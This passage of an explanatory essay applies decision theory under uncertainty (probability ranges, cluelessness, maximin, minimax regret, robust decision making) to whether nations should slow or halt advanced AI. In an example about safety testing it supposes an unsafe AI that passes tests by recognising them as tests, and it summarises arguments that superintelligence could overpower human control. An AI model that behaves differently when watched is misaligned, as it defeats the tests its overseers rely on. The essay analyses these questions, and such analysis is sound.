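If k is 10%, the slowdown lowers the total risk from 10% to 7.5%. If k is 30%, the slowdown raises it from 14% to 17.5%. The slowdown makes no difference to the total risk when k is about 18%. A government that can only say that k is between 10% and 30% doesn't know whether slowing down is good or bad, even though every other number in the example is exact.

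E-admissibility and maximality allow either choice. Maxmin expected utility rules out the slowdown, because the worst case is 17.5% with the slowdown and 14% without it. In the three-option table, the same rule ruled out building. A cautious rule therefore doesn't always favour going slower, because the worst case depends on what the rival does.

A different kind of slowdown can clearly reduce the total risk even if no one learns more about k. Suppose both countries slow down under an agreement, so that the first country's developers keep their 80% chance of being first. The total risk is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2k. Whatever k is, this is 4 percentage points lower than without a slowdown. The agreement might not hold, and a government that doubts it should include the chance of cheating in the calculation. But it may be easier to estimate how well inspectors could detect cheating than how dangerous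 a rival's future system would be.

### Ignorance that cancels and ignorance that does not

Almost any action has effects that nobody can foresee, but most people don't think this stops them from choosing. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why this attitude is often reasonable and why it sometimes isn't.

Her example of a harmless act is helping an old lady across the road. The delay changes the timing of both people's journeys home, which slightly changes the movements of other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. Conceiving even a few seconds earlier or later would almost certainly produce a different child. That child will affect others in turn, and one of the people who exist as a result could be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

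These effects cancel out in expected value, though not in fact. If 10,000 separate effects were each equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, the total would typically be about 80 units from zero, far more than the value of one safe crossing. The effects cancel in expected value because, for any story in which helping the lady leads to a dictator, there is an exactly matching story in which not helping her does, and nobody has any reason to believe one more than the other. The principle of indifference therefore gives the two stories equal credence. Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule but thinks it clearly works for stories that match this exactly.

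Complex cluelessness arises when people have some reason to think that one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other action, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is giving out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments aren't symmetrical, because they are about different things, such as new inventions on one side and damage to the natural world on the other. No sensible principle requires giving a claim a probability of 50% whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

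The national slowdown is a complex case of this kind. It could allow more time for safety work and also give a careless rival a lead, and these effects work through different mechanisms, with different evidence for each. If all anyone knew was that a slowdown would somehow change history, the case would be like that of the old lady, and the unknown effects would cancel out. Greaves mentions going to war and raising taxes as examples of large government decisions with the same structure.

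*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that even the simple cases are a problem. Greaves is tentative about the complex cases. She grants that a rational person might just settle on some credence and act on it, and she notes that choosing a degree course or a job has the same structure, yet most people make these choices without feeling paralysed.

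### Mosquito nets and the far future

Mogensen builds on Greaves's example to show how much using a range of probabilities can permit. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Most people who want to do the most good they can would think the malaria charity is the obvious choice.

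Mogensen argues that donors who care about all future people equally and follow maximality are not required to fund bed nets rather than wishes. Saving children's lives affects population growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and any of these might slightly change the risk of human extinction. He cites Bostrom's estimate that lowering that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The effect of the nets on extinction risk could therefore outweigh the lives they save, and nobody knows whether they raise or lower that risk. Some credences that fit the evidence would favour the nets and others would favour the wishes, so maximality permits funding either.

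Mogensen doubts that it would help to work directly on reducing extinction risk instead, for example from AI, because the results would show up over centuries or longer, so there is little evidence about which efforts succeed. Some work on AI can be tested much sooner, as when researchers moved the coin in a video game and saw the system's behaviour improve. But such a test shows whether a fix changes a system's behaviour, not whether it improves humanity's long-term future, since safer systems might also encourage companies to build faster.

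His argument depends on an intuition, which he says he can't prove, that the evidence is weak enough for some reasonable credences to favour the wishes. He is inclined to believe the usual ranking of the charities. The argument also depends on giving the far future enormous weight. Someone who mainly cares about people who will be alive in the next 50 years has a strong case for the nets. Focusing on those 50 years doesn't settle whether to slow AI down, because the rival might cause a catastrophe within that time.

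### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

So far the committee has disagreed only about the columns in the table. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people who care about every consequence for everyone face a harder problem, because they can't conceive of many of the futures that would decide which action is better. He argues that they can't rely on intuition to account for these futures accurately enough when judging which strategy is best, so they should suspend judgment between strategies.

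Unknown outcomes may be more like the complex cases than like the old lady's, where they cancel. When people discover a new consequence, they learn something about the kind of consequence they have been missing. A forecaster who discovers that safety research helped companies sell more powerful systems should expect other unnoticed effects of a similar kind, and so has a reason to think that the unknown effects tend in one direction.

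The three-option table can be used to estimate how much a missing column could matter. Suppose the advisers have capped q at 10%, so delay is worth at least 32. They then add a column, with probability u, for everything nobody has thought of, and keep the relative chances of the other columns the same. Assume that, at worst, delay ends in a catastrophe worth −400 in that column and not building leaves things as they are. Delay's lead over not building is then at least 32(1 − u) − 400u, which is positive as long as u is below about 7.4%. People who think u is lower than that can still rule out not building.

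If the worst result is instead −80 billion, as it might be for someone who counts millions of years of future lives, u has to be below about one in 2.5 billion. Nobody could claim such confidence in a list of outcomes. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore much stronger against people who try to add up all consequences for all time than against a government responsible for a limited number of people over a limited period.

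DiGiovanni (2026) restated the steps of the argument in *Cluelessness* and invited criticism. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, agrees with Elga that credences should be exact and so rejects the argument, which relies on ranges.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks there is no good answer to how someone who uses a range of probabilities should act. He imagines offering this person two bets on some claim H, for example that it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming and learns nothing about H in between.

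| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5, so it makes no sense to turn both down. A person with an exact credence in H never will, because bet A has a positive expected value if that credence is below 60%, and bet B does if it is above 40%. But if a person's credence in H runs from 10% to 80%, E-admissibility and maximality allow them to refuse bet A and then refuse bet B, which leaves them with nothing instead of 5.

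Elga considers several ways to fix this problem. People could bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%, but then they might as well have had that exact credence from the start. Alternatively, their range could narrow when they act, so that refusing bet A commits them to a high credence in H. But then someone who puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain, even though choosing a coat is no evidence about the weather.

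A rule could instead require people to stick to a plan, or forbid them to refuse both bets. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused bet A, accepting or refusing bet B has the same results for her as if she had never been offered A. So if she may refuse B when she was never offered A, he argues, she may also refuse it after refusing A.

His argument doesn't work against maxmin expected utility, as he acknowledged in the *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who follows that rule and thinks ahead sees that if they accept A, they will also accept B, because B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of 5, and that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and get nothing. So they accept both.

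Bradley and Steele (2014) also defend the more permissive rules in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* They argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no good decision rule existed, this wouldn't show that the beliefs were at fault. The same kind of argument would prove that any two good things can be compared, which is hard to believe.

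As a simple precaution, a government can also consider linked decisions together where possible. Taking both bets is better than taking neither at every credence, so maximality itself excludes taking neither when someone chooses from the whole table at once. A ministry that can't tell whether advanced AI is near might reject one safety programme that is worth having only if it is near, and later reject another that is worth having only if it is far away. If officials had considered the programmes together, they could have seen that the pair was worth having in either case. Elga's example is a better reason to take this precaution than to invent an exact probability.

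### Learning that widens the range

New evidence usually narrows a range, but it can also widen one, which philosophers call dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether a statement X is true. A friend who does know writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the markings that show which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with "X" facing up, so it has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Your credence in heads must now match your credence in X, which runs from 0% to 100%. The range would have been just as wide if "not X" had landed facing up.

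White objects that you knew beforehand that you would end up with this range whatever happened, so it is odd to have started at 50%. He also thinks that seeing "X" shouldn't affect your belief about the toss at all. Thinking of the range as a committee largely answers the second objection. A member who is nearly certain that X is true should take "X" as strong evidence of heads, and a member who is nearly certain that X is false should take it as strong evidence of tails. Each reacts sensibly. They already disagreed about X, but that made no difference to their views on the toss until they saw "X". The two results also aren't really the same, because the members who move towards heads after "X" move towards tails after "not X".

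Something similar can happen when developers test an AI system. Suppose they have a credence of exactly 50% that the system is safe. Safe systems always pass the test, while unsafe ones pass only if they recognise it as a test, and nobody has any idea how likely that is. If the system passes, someone who is sure that no system recognises the test should have a credence of 100% that it is safe, and someone who is sure that they all do should stay at 50%. The developers' exact 50% therefore becomes a range from 50% to 100%. This is milder than White's case, because a failed test would have proved the system unsafe. The range is wide because the developers don't know how much a pass means, so it would be strange to count its width against using ranges.

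Dilation causes a practical problem for maxmin expected utility. Suppose you can bet on White's coin, winning 12 if it landed heads and losing 10 if it landed tails. If you haven't looked at the coin, the bet has an expected value of 1 and you accept it. After you see either side, the lowest expected value you must consider is −10, so you refuse. Because you can predict this, you would pay a small sum to avoid looking if you followed the rule. Elga mentions the same weakness in his errata. A government that followed the rule strictly could pay to avoid seeing the results of a safety test, which is a serious objection to using the rule without exceptions.

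### Whether a rule that permits everything is any use

In the first version of the table, two of the three rules allowed the minister to make any choice. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that ranges lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this misses the point, since one reason for using ranges is to represent options that people can't compare. That is a reasonable defence of ranges as a description of what people believe, but it is little help to someone who has to decide by a deadline.

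Greaves sees a related difficulty. If a rule permits both of two actions, a person who follows it can pick either, like the donkey in the old story who should have eaten either of two equally good piles of hay. But people who face a complex case feel worse off than the donkey. She suggests that it may be indeterminate whether each action is permitted. This describes the discomfort better, though it doesn't help anyone choose.

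Ranges are more useful for finding out what evidence the minister needs. The advisers can rule out not building once they can show that q is below 1/6, and they can rule out building now once they can show that p is at least 4%. Research that narrowed q from between 1% and 20% to between 5% and 12% would help the minister decide. Showing only that q was at least 5% would leave the same three options if p could still be as low as 1%. The minister can also choose among the permitted actions for other reasons, such as existing promises or what voters would accept.

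Choosing the ends of the range raises some of the same problems as choosing an exact number. If q is at most 16%, delay is worth at least 3.2, and a minister who follows maxmin expected utility will delay. If the upper limit is 17%, delay could be worth as little as −1.6, and the same minister won't build at all. Advisers who couldn't honestly choose between 5% and 15% as a single estimate may find it no easier to choose between 16% and 17% as a limit. Some philosophers would let extreme probabilities belong to the range only to a degree, but the minister would then have to decide how much weight to give them.

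## Guarding against the worst outcome or the largest regret

A minister whose advisers can't defend a probability, or even a range, can still choose by comparing the results in the three-option table. Decision theorists developed several rules for doing this in the mid-twentieth century. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) recalls that most theorists favoured maximin or a variant of it from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, then turned to expected value because they found that maximin often led to unacceptable decisions.

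### Three rules that need no probabilities

In the formulas below, v(a, s) is the value of action a in state s.

Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. A person who follows it chooses the action whose worst result, minₛ v(a, s), is highest. The worst results in the three-option table are −400 for building now, −400 for delay and 0 for not building, so the minister does not build. The choice would be the same if a catastrophe were worth −1 or −4 million, because maximin uses only the order of the results, not their size.

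The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed counting the best result as well. The person picks a weight α between 0 and 1, which is higher the more optimistic they are, and gives each action the score

α × maxₛ v(a, s) + (1 − α) × minₛ v(a, s).

Building now scores 100α − 400(1 − α), or 500α − 400. Delay scores 480α − 400, and not building scores 0. The minister therefore builds now if α is above 0.8 and otherwise does not build. Delay never wins, because it has the same worst result as building now and a slightly lower best result. The table's middle column, where delay is better than building now by 480, does not affect the scores.

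Savage, whose theorem supports expected value, also set out minimax regret. The regret of an action in a state is how far it falls short of the best action in that state:

r(a, s) = best(s) − v(a, s),

where best(s) is the highest value that any available action has in state s. The person chooses the action whose largest regret, maxₛ r(a, s), is smallest. The best results in the three columns are 100, 80 and 0, which gives these regrets:

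| | Safe anyway | Safe only with preparation | Unsafe either way | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 480 | 400 | 480 |
| Delay and prepare | 20 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Do not build | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret also leads the minister not to build, because wrongly refusing to build forgoes at most 100, while wrongly building now can lose 480.

These rules avoid the main problem with equal weights. When every case got the same probability, dividing "safe anyway" into 38 kinds changed the best action. Here it changes nothing, because 38 columns with the same results have the same best and worst values as one column. Adding a column with new results can still change the choice, however unlikely that column is.

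### A rival that builds anyway

The zeros in the bottom row depend on nobody else building advanced AI. Suppose instead that if this country halts, a rival builds it without preparing. If AI is safe anyway, this country still gets some of the benefit, say 60. In the other two states, it suffers the catastrophe that the rival causes. Suppose also that this country is far enough ahead to delay without the rival overtaking it.

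| | Safe anyway | Safe only with preparation | Unsafe either way | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −400 | −400 | 480 |
| Delay and prepare | 80 | 80 | −400 | 20 |
| Do not build | 60 | −400 | −400 | 480 |

Every action now has a worst result of −400, so maximin ranks them equally. Hurwicz's rule favours building now for any α above 0, because building now has the highest best result. Minimax regret favours delay by a wide margin. If AI is unsafe either way, all three actions end in the same catastrophe, so none carries any regret. Delay does worse than the best action only if AI is safe anyway, and then by only 20. Delay is at least as good as not building in every column, so this country would gain nothing by halting alone rather than delaying, whatever the probabilities.

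This result depends on the assumption about delay. If the rival would overtake a country that delays, delay also yields 60, −400 and −400. The largest regrets are then 0 for building now and 40 for each of the other two actions, so minimax regret favours building now. Minimax regret has now favoured each of the three actions in turn, although only the rival's behaviour has changed.

Officials who choose one of these tables are judging how the rival is likely to behave, which reintroduces a kind of probability. They can avoid this by putting all three kinds of rival into one table with nine columns. The largest regret is then 400 for delay and 480 for both building now and not building, so the regret rule narrowly favours delay. Maximin still gives a tie.

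### The case for halting development

The best-known argument for halting comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. They propose an international treaty, which MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out in full. Countries that join would agree not to develop superintelligence and to stop any work that materially advances towards it.

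The draft extends the ban this far because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence. A ban on the final step alone would be useless if developers could take that step by accident. MIRI also advises against starting with smaller measures that leave a later halt possible. It thinks the situation is already out of control and isn't confident that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI thinks the treaty has to cover the whole world because a single superintelligence built by a country outside it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

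MIRI's technical governance team published a more detailed version in November 2025, which would start with an agreement between the United States and China. Under the main limits in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would monitor any training run that uses more than 10²² calculations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. By 2025, about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵, which is ten times the legal limit. Anyone who owns more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth) would have to move them to monitored facilities. Narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

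The treaty is meant to restore the zeros in the bottom row of the three-option table by stopping the rival too. MIRI hopes that a halt would give researchers time to work out how to design superhuman AI safely, so a successful halt could become a very long version of "delay and prepare" rather than a decision never to build.

This argument is only partly precautionary, though people often describe it that way. In a precautionary argument, the possibility of serious harm justifies protective measures before anyone has proved the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares do appeal to ignorance about when superintelligence will arrive, but MIRI's summary calls catastrophe the most likely outcome of building it, which is a claim about probability. If "most likely" means more than half, building now has an expected value below −150 in the three-option table. Someone who accepts their estimate can therefore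 reject building now without using maximin.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examine the decision heads of government face about whether to sign the treaty. They compare the consequences of each mistake. If governments wrongly continue, the result is extinction. If they wrongly halt, they lose economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't sign or that cheat. This comparison of regrets, made in words, resembles the original table, in which wrongly refusing to build leads to much less regret than wrongly building.

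They also list both choices as reversible, since a country that signs can later withdraw and a country that refuses can later sign. Withdrawal under MIRI's plan would take 12 months' notice. But a country that refuses can sign later only while nobody has built a superintelligence that people can't control. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first such failure is final, a country could lose this option without warning.

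Barrett and colleagues divide the book's argument into four claims: that current methods can produce superintelligence, that it would not share human goals, that it would overpower human control, and that people would get no second attempt. To justify the treaty, its supporters also have to show that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book gives far less support for these two claims. This gap matters because a halt can be worse than delay even when the danger is real, as the table with the rival shows.

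### When maximin is a reasonable rule

The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice but thought it suited only special circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, giving up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid it seems sensible. Gardiner recommends avoiding the worst case when four conditions hold:

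- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results that people can hardly accept.
- The threat is realistic.

AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable results, because extinction is one possible result. People disagree about whether reliable probabilities exist. Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities. But he also doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years.

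The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases cares a great deal about what a halt would give up, and Sunstein lists money, health and safety among the extraordinary gains that people would lose by eliminating AI's worst case. In the three-option table, delaying instead of building now gives up only 20 if AI is safe, but the worst result remains possible. Not building removes the worst result but gives up all the gains from AI. Gardiner's example includes an option that is completely safe and gives up little, and the table has no such option.

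Gardiner applies the condition more loosely. He thinks climate change meets it because the cost of cutting emissions, though large, is manageable and small compared with the possible damage. A halt might also meet that standard, particularly if people could keep the narrow medical and scientific systems that MIRI would allow. But "manageable" is a much weaker requirement than "care little", and someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure could reasonably reject the weaker standard.

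Sunstein considers how much people would lose by following maximin, rather than requiring that they care little about the gains. Suppose one option has a best result of 10 and a worst result of −5, and another has 15 and −6. Maximin selects the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when the option it selects has a far better worst case than the alternative, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not itself cause extreme losses.

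In the original three-option table, not building meets the requirement about worst cases (0 against −400) but does less well on gains (0 against 100). If a rival builds anyway, not building fails on worst cases too. The maximin argument is therefore much stronger for an agreement that binds every capable country than for one country stopping alone.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but allowed for exceptions. He later took a more favourable view, concluding that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as an example. Strong measures need not mean a halt, and he also tells regulators to consider the best cases, which may promise "miracles".

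*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of separate precautionary practices fit people's intuitions better than a single principle does. It takes these practices from navigational systems and argues that no one can rank them from weak to strong.

### Letting a remote possibility decide

Harsanyi's main objection is that maximin bases a choice entirely on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but the person has to fly there the next day, and the plane might crash. The worst result of choosing the Chicago job is death, so maximin requires the person to take the dull job, however safe the flight and however much better the other job. Harsanyi adds that a person who always followed maximin could never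 cross a street, because a car might hit them.

The three-option table has the same feature. If scientists proved that the combined probability of the two dangerous columns was one in a billion, a minister using maximin would still choose not to build, even though building now would have by far the highest expected value.

Defenders answer that people know roughly how often planes crash, and that Gardiner recommends the rule only where no such figures exist. Sunstein agrees that the usual charge of infinite risk aversion fails when nobody can assign any probability. But he admits that the charge succeeds when people know the probability lies in a narrow, low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. People rarely know nothing about a danger, so defenders have to say how much knowledge makes the rule inappropriate. Maxmin expected utility avoids an abrupt switch from applying the rule to abandoning it,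 though somebody still has to choose the range of probabilities to consider.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is another reply. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to accept some such requirement. It excludes the plane that has a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing. But it also requires a judgment of likelihood, a puzzle Sunstein notices too, because people can't call a threat far-fetched without some idea of how probable it is. The requirement is still useful, because officials may agree that a risk is not negligible without agreeing on whether it is 3% or 30%.

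A more promising reply drops the claim that only the worst case matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known exactly. Suppose a cautious minister doubles the weight of catastrophe, treating a 15% probability as 30%. The value of building now falls from an ordinary expected value of 25 to −50, so not building is better. Doubling a one-in-a-billion chance makes almost no difference, so this minister would still take the flight to Chicago. This answers Harsanyi's objection well, but it requires the minister to use probabilities again.

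Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but says this happens only when expected value would have led to a choice as good or nearly as good. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that, because they don't think catastrophe is unlikely. Their dispute with someone who puts the risk at 1% is mainly about the probability, and maximin can't settle it.

### Catastrophe under every option

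If every option could end in catastrophe, a rule that forbids risking catastrophe rules out every option. Sunstein warns that maximin has serious problems when removing one worst case creates other uncertain risks. A halt on AI could create such risks. If other measures fail, MIRI's plan would allow countries to use cyberattacks or military force against facilities that are developing superintelligence, which could start a catastrophic war between nuclear powers. Barrett and colleagues add that the argument for the treaty leaves out disasters caused by less capable AI, for instance through malicious use or the slow decay of institutions.

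MIRI replies that countries afraid of superintelligence might also attack one another without a treaty. It hopes that inspections and a way to settle disputes would make such attacks less likely, and its plan permits force only in an emergency or after other measures have failed. Maximin doesn't help answer the factual question of whether the treaty would reduce the overall risk of war.

Maximin can still rank the options if one catastrophe is worse than another. Suppose the minister adds a column in which enforcing a halt leads to a war worth −200. The worst result of not building becomes −200, which is still better than −400, the worst result of building. If the war could cause extinction, the two options tie because their worst results are equal.

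A common way to break ties is to compare the second-worst results. Rawls favoured a similar rule for comparing societies, starting with the worst-off person and moving to the next if there is a tie. In the table with a rival, delay's results from worst to best are −400, 80 and 80. The second-worst result of every other action is −400, so the tie-breaker selects delay. This choice is sensible in that case, because delay saves everyone in a state where the other actions don't.

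Maximin is also harder to apply when there are many dangers at once. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. It could afford to remove any one of the catastrophes, but might then have no money left for the likely disasters. A government that spent everything on preventing an AI catastrophe would need a reason other than maximin for choosing that danger over a pandemic or a nuclear war.

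### How the other options affect regret

A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the original options ranks best. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to build advanced AI and put it in charge of the whole economy at once. The programme is worth 500 if AI is safe anyway and −1,000 in the other two states. The best result in "safe anyway" rises from 100 to 500, so the regret of every other action in that state rises by 400.

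| | Largest regret without the crash programme | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 480 | 480 |
| Delay and prepare | 400 | 420 |
| Do not build | 100 | 500 |
| Crash programme | – | 1,080 |

The minister now chooses to delay rather than not build, even though the crash programme ranks last and the minister has learned nothing new about the danger of AI or the results of the other three actions. A defender could say that the proposal shows how much a cautious government might miss. But then a lobbyist could change the decision just by proposing something reckless. This can't happen under maximin or expected value, because each action's score depends only on its own row.

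Analysts can limit the problem by comparing each action with the best possible one, rather than the best on a list. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) do this for climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models of the climate and the economy from different published assumptions about growth, emissions, warming and damage. They worked out the best path for cutting emissions in each model, then calculated how much worse that path would do in every other model than the other model's own best path. Adding another path would not change the regrets already calculated, though adding another model could change which path is chosen.

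The path that minimised the largest regret stopped net emissions by 2050. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave the 100 models equal weight and maximised expected welfare, the best path took nearly thirty years longer. This is because cutting too little can be much worse than cutting too much. The largest regret from emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than was best was about fifteen times as high as from emitting that much less than was best. The worst cases were futures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Rennels and colleagues kept each path fixed from the start, whereas real governments could change course as they learned which future they were in.

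## Choosing policies that work tolerably in many futures

Rennels and colleagues judged each path for cutting emissions by its worst result across 100 models. A less demanding test, using the same kind of simulation, is to count the futures in which a policy does well enough. Robust decision making is based on this test. Researchers at RAND developed the method around 2000, and RAND uses it to help plan water supplies, energy systems and coastal defences.

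### How robust decision making works

Planners usually make a forecast and then choose the policy that suits it. If they can't agree on the forecast, they get stuck, and if the forecast is wrong, the policy may fail badly. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend giving up the single best-estimate future. Analysts start with the policies instead and find out what would make each one fail:

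1. They list what they don't know, the policies on offer, the computer models that connect policies to results, and the measures of success.
2. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and combine values from these ranges into hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They run every policy through every future and record how well it does.
4. They use a search program to find what the failures have in common, such as a dry climate together with fast population growth.
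5. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, or invent a new one, and repeat the test.

Older scenario planning relied on two or three written stories about the future, because people can't keep many more in mind. A computer can handle thousands, including combinations that nobody would have thought to write down. People who disagree about how likely a drought is may still agree that a plan would fail in one, so they can work on that weakness together.

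The analysts don't have to recommend a single policy. Robert Lempert, one of the method's developers, wrote with colleagues in 2006 that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. In practice, though, its developers also recommend choosing the policy that is good enough in the widest range of futures, a rule philosophers call robust satisficing.

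### A carbon tax in 1,611 futures

Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study, published in 2000, in which David Robalino and Lempert examined whether a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise energy-saving technology. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy, and both together.

Robalino and Lempert's model simulated a varied population of energy users. The users' choices affected the economy and government policy, which affected later choices. Some inputs were well known, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before the industrial revolution, about 280 parts per million. For others, the researchers could find only a range. For example, published estimates suggested that a 10% rise in energy costs would change economic growth by between 0% and 1%.

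There were far too many combinations of inputs to run, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those and held the rest at their averages. In each future, they scored a policy by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best of the three policies.

The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the new technologies improved considerably as more people bought them or people learned about the technologies by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also compared the policies under different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy with these features. The combination was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or high. Two officials who disagreed about how likely severe climate damage was could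 therefore still prefer the same policy.

Because the 1,611 futures were only a sample, the last step was to search the full range for counterexamples. An analyst who finds one can revise the policy or the sample and start again.

This study shows what the method produces, but not that governments choose better when they use it. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that this claim needs testing. Mogensen and Thorstad think the method is too young to have a suitable track record, because the policies it helps to choose take decades to show results.

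### Info-gap theory and adaptive pathways

Analysts using info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also look for results that are good enough, but they start from a best estimate. They work out how wrong the estimate could be before each policy stops meeting a requirement, and prefer the policy with the largest margin. Suppose the minister's best estimate in the three-option table is 5% for both "safe only with preparation" (p) and "unsafe either way" (q), and the requirement is an expected gain of 30. Building now still meets the requirement if both probabilities are up to 2 percentage points higher than estimated, while delay meets it up to about 5.4 points, so delay is more robust. The method's weakness is that a poor estimate puts the starting point in the wrong place.

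With adaptive pathways, planners choose a sequence of measures. They work out what conditions would make each measure inadequate and which measures could follow it. A coastal town might raise its flood wall now and keep a strip of land free so that it can build a barrier if the sea rises by more than half a metre. Robust decision making can also test such sequences, treating each one as a policy.

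### The three-option table with a pass mark

The minister can apply "good enough in most futures" to the three-option table by treating each pair of p and q values as one future. As before, both probabilities lie between 1% and 20%. Building now has an expected value of 100 − 500(p + q), delay has 80 − 480q, and not building has 0. The table below gives the share of the range in which each action reaches a required expected value.

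| Required expected value | Build now | Delay and prepare | Do not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least −20 | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 0 | 45% | 82% | 100% |
| At least 30 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| At least 80 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The choice depends on the requirement, which the method does not specify how to set. A minister who wants only to avoid an expected loss should not build, because not building meets that requirement in every case. One who requires a gain of 30 should delay, and one who requires 80 should build now, although even building now almost always falls short of 80. If the requirement rises from 0 to 1, the share of cases in which not building meets it drops from 100% to 0%, even though the value of not building is unchanged.

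The share of the range in which a policy passes also depends on the scale used for q. The figure of 50% for delay treats every percentage point of q as equally important. A statistician might instead treat every doubling as equally important, so that the stretch from 1% to 2% counts as much as the stretch from 10% to 20%. Delay then reaches 30 in 78% of the range. If the minister wants a policy that passes in at least two thirds of futures, delay fails on the first scale and passes on the second. This is the same problem as Bertrand's chord. The minister kept a range to avoid choosing exact probabilities, but calculating a share of that range gives equal weight to the points inside it.

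The revision step is more useful than the shares. Delay misses the requirement of 30 whenever q is above about 10.4%, because the developers always build at the end. Suppose the minister adds a rule that they must cancel the project if tests during the delay show that AI is unsafe either way. Suppose also that the tests catch half of such cases, never raise a false alarm and cost nothing. The expected value of delay then becomes 80 − 280q, which is at least 30 in 89% of the range and never falls below 0. As long as the tests work, the revised policy is better than the old one at every value of q, so it is an improvement however anyone weights the range.

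### Whether "good enough in most futures" is a rational rule

Nobody can yet point to a record of success for robust satisficing, so Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether it makes sense in theory. It is appealing because a policy that is best under one estimate may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well.

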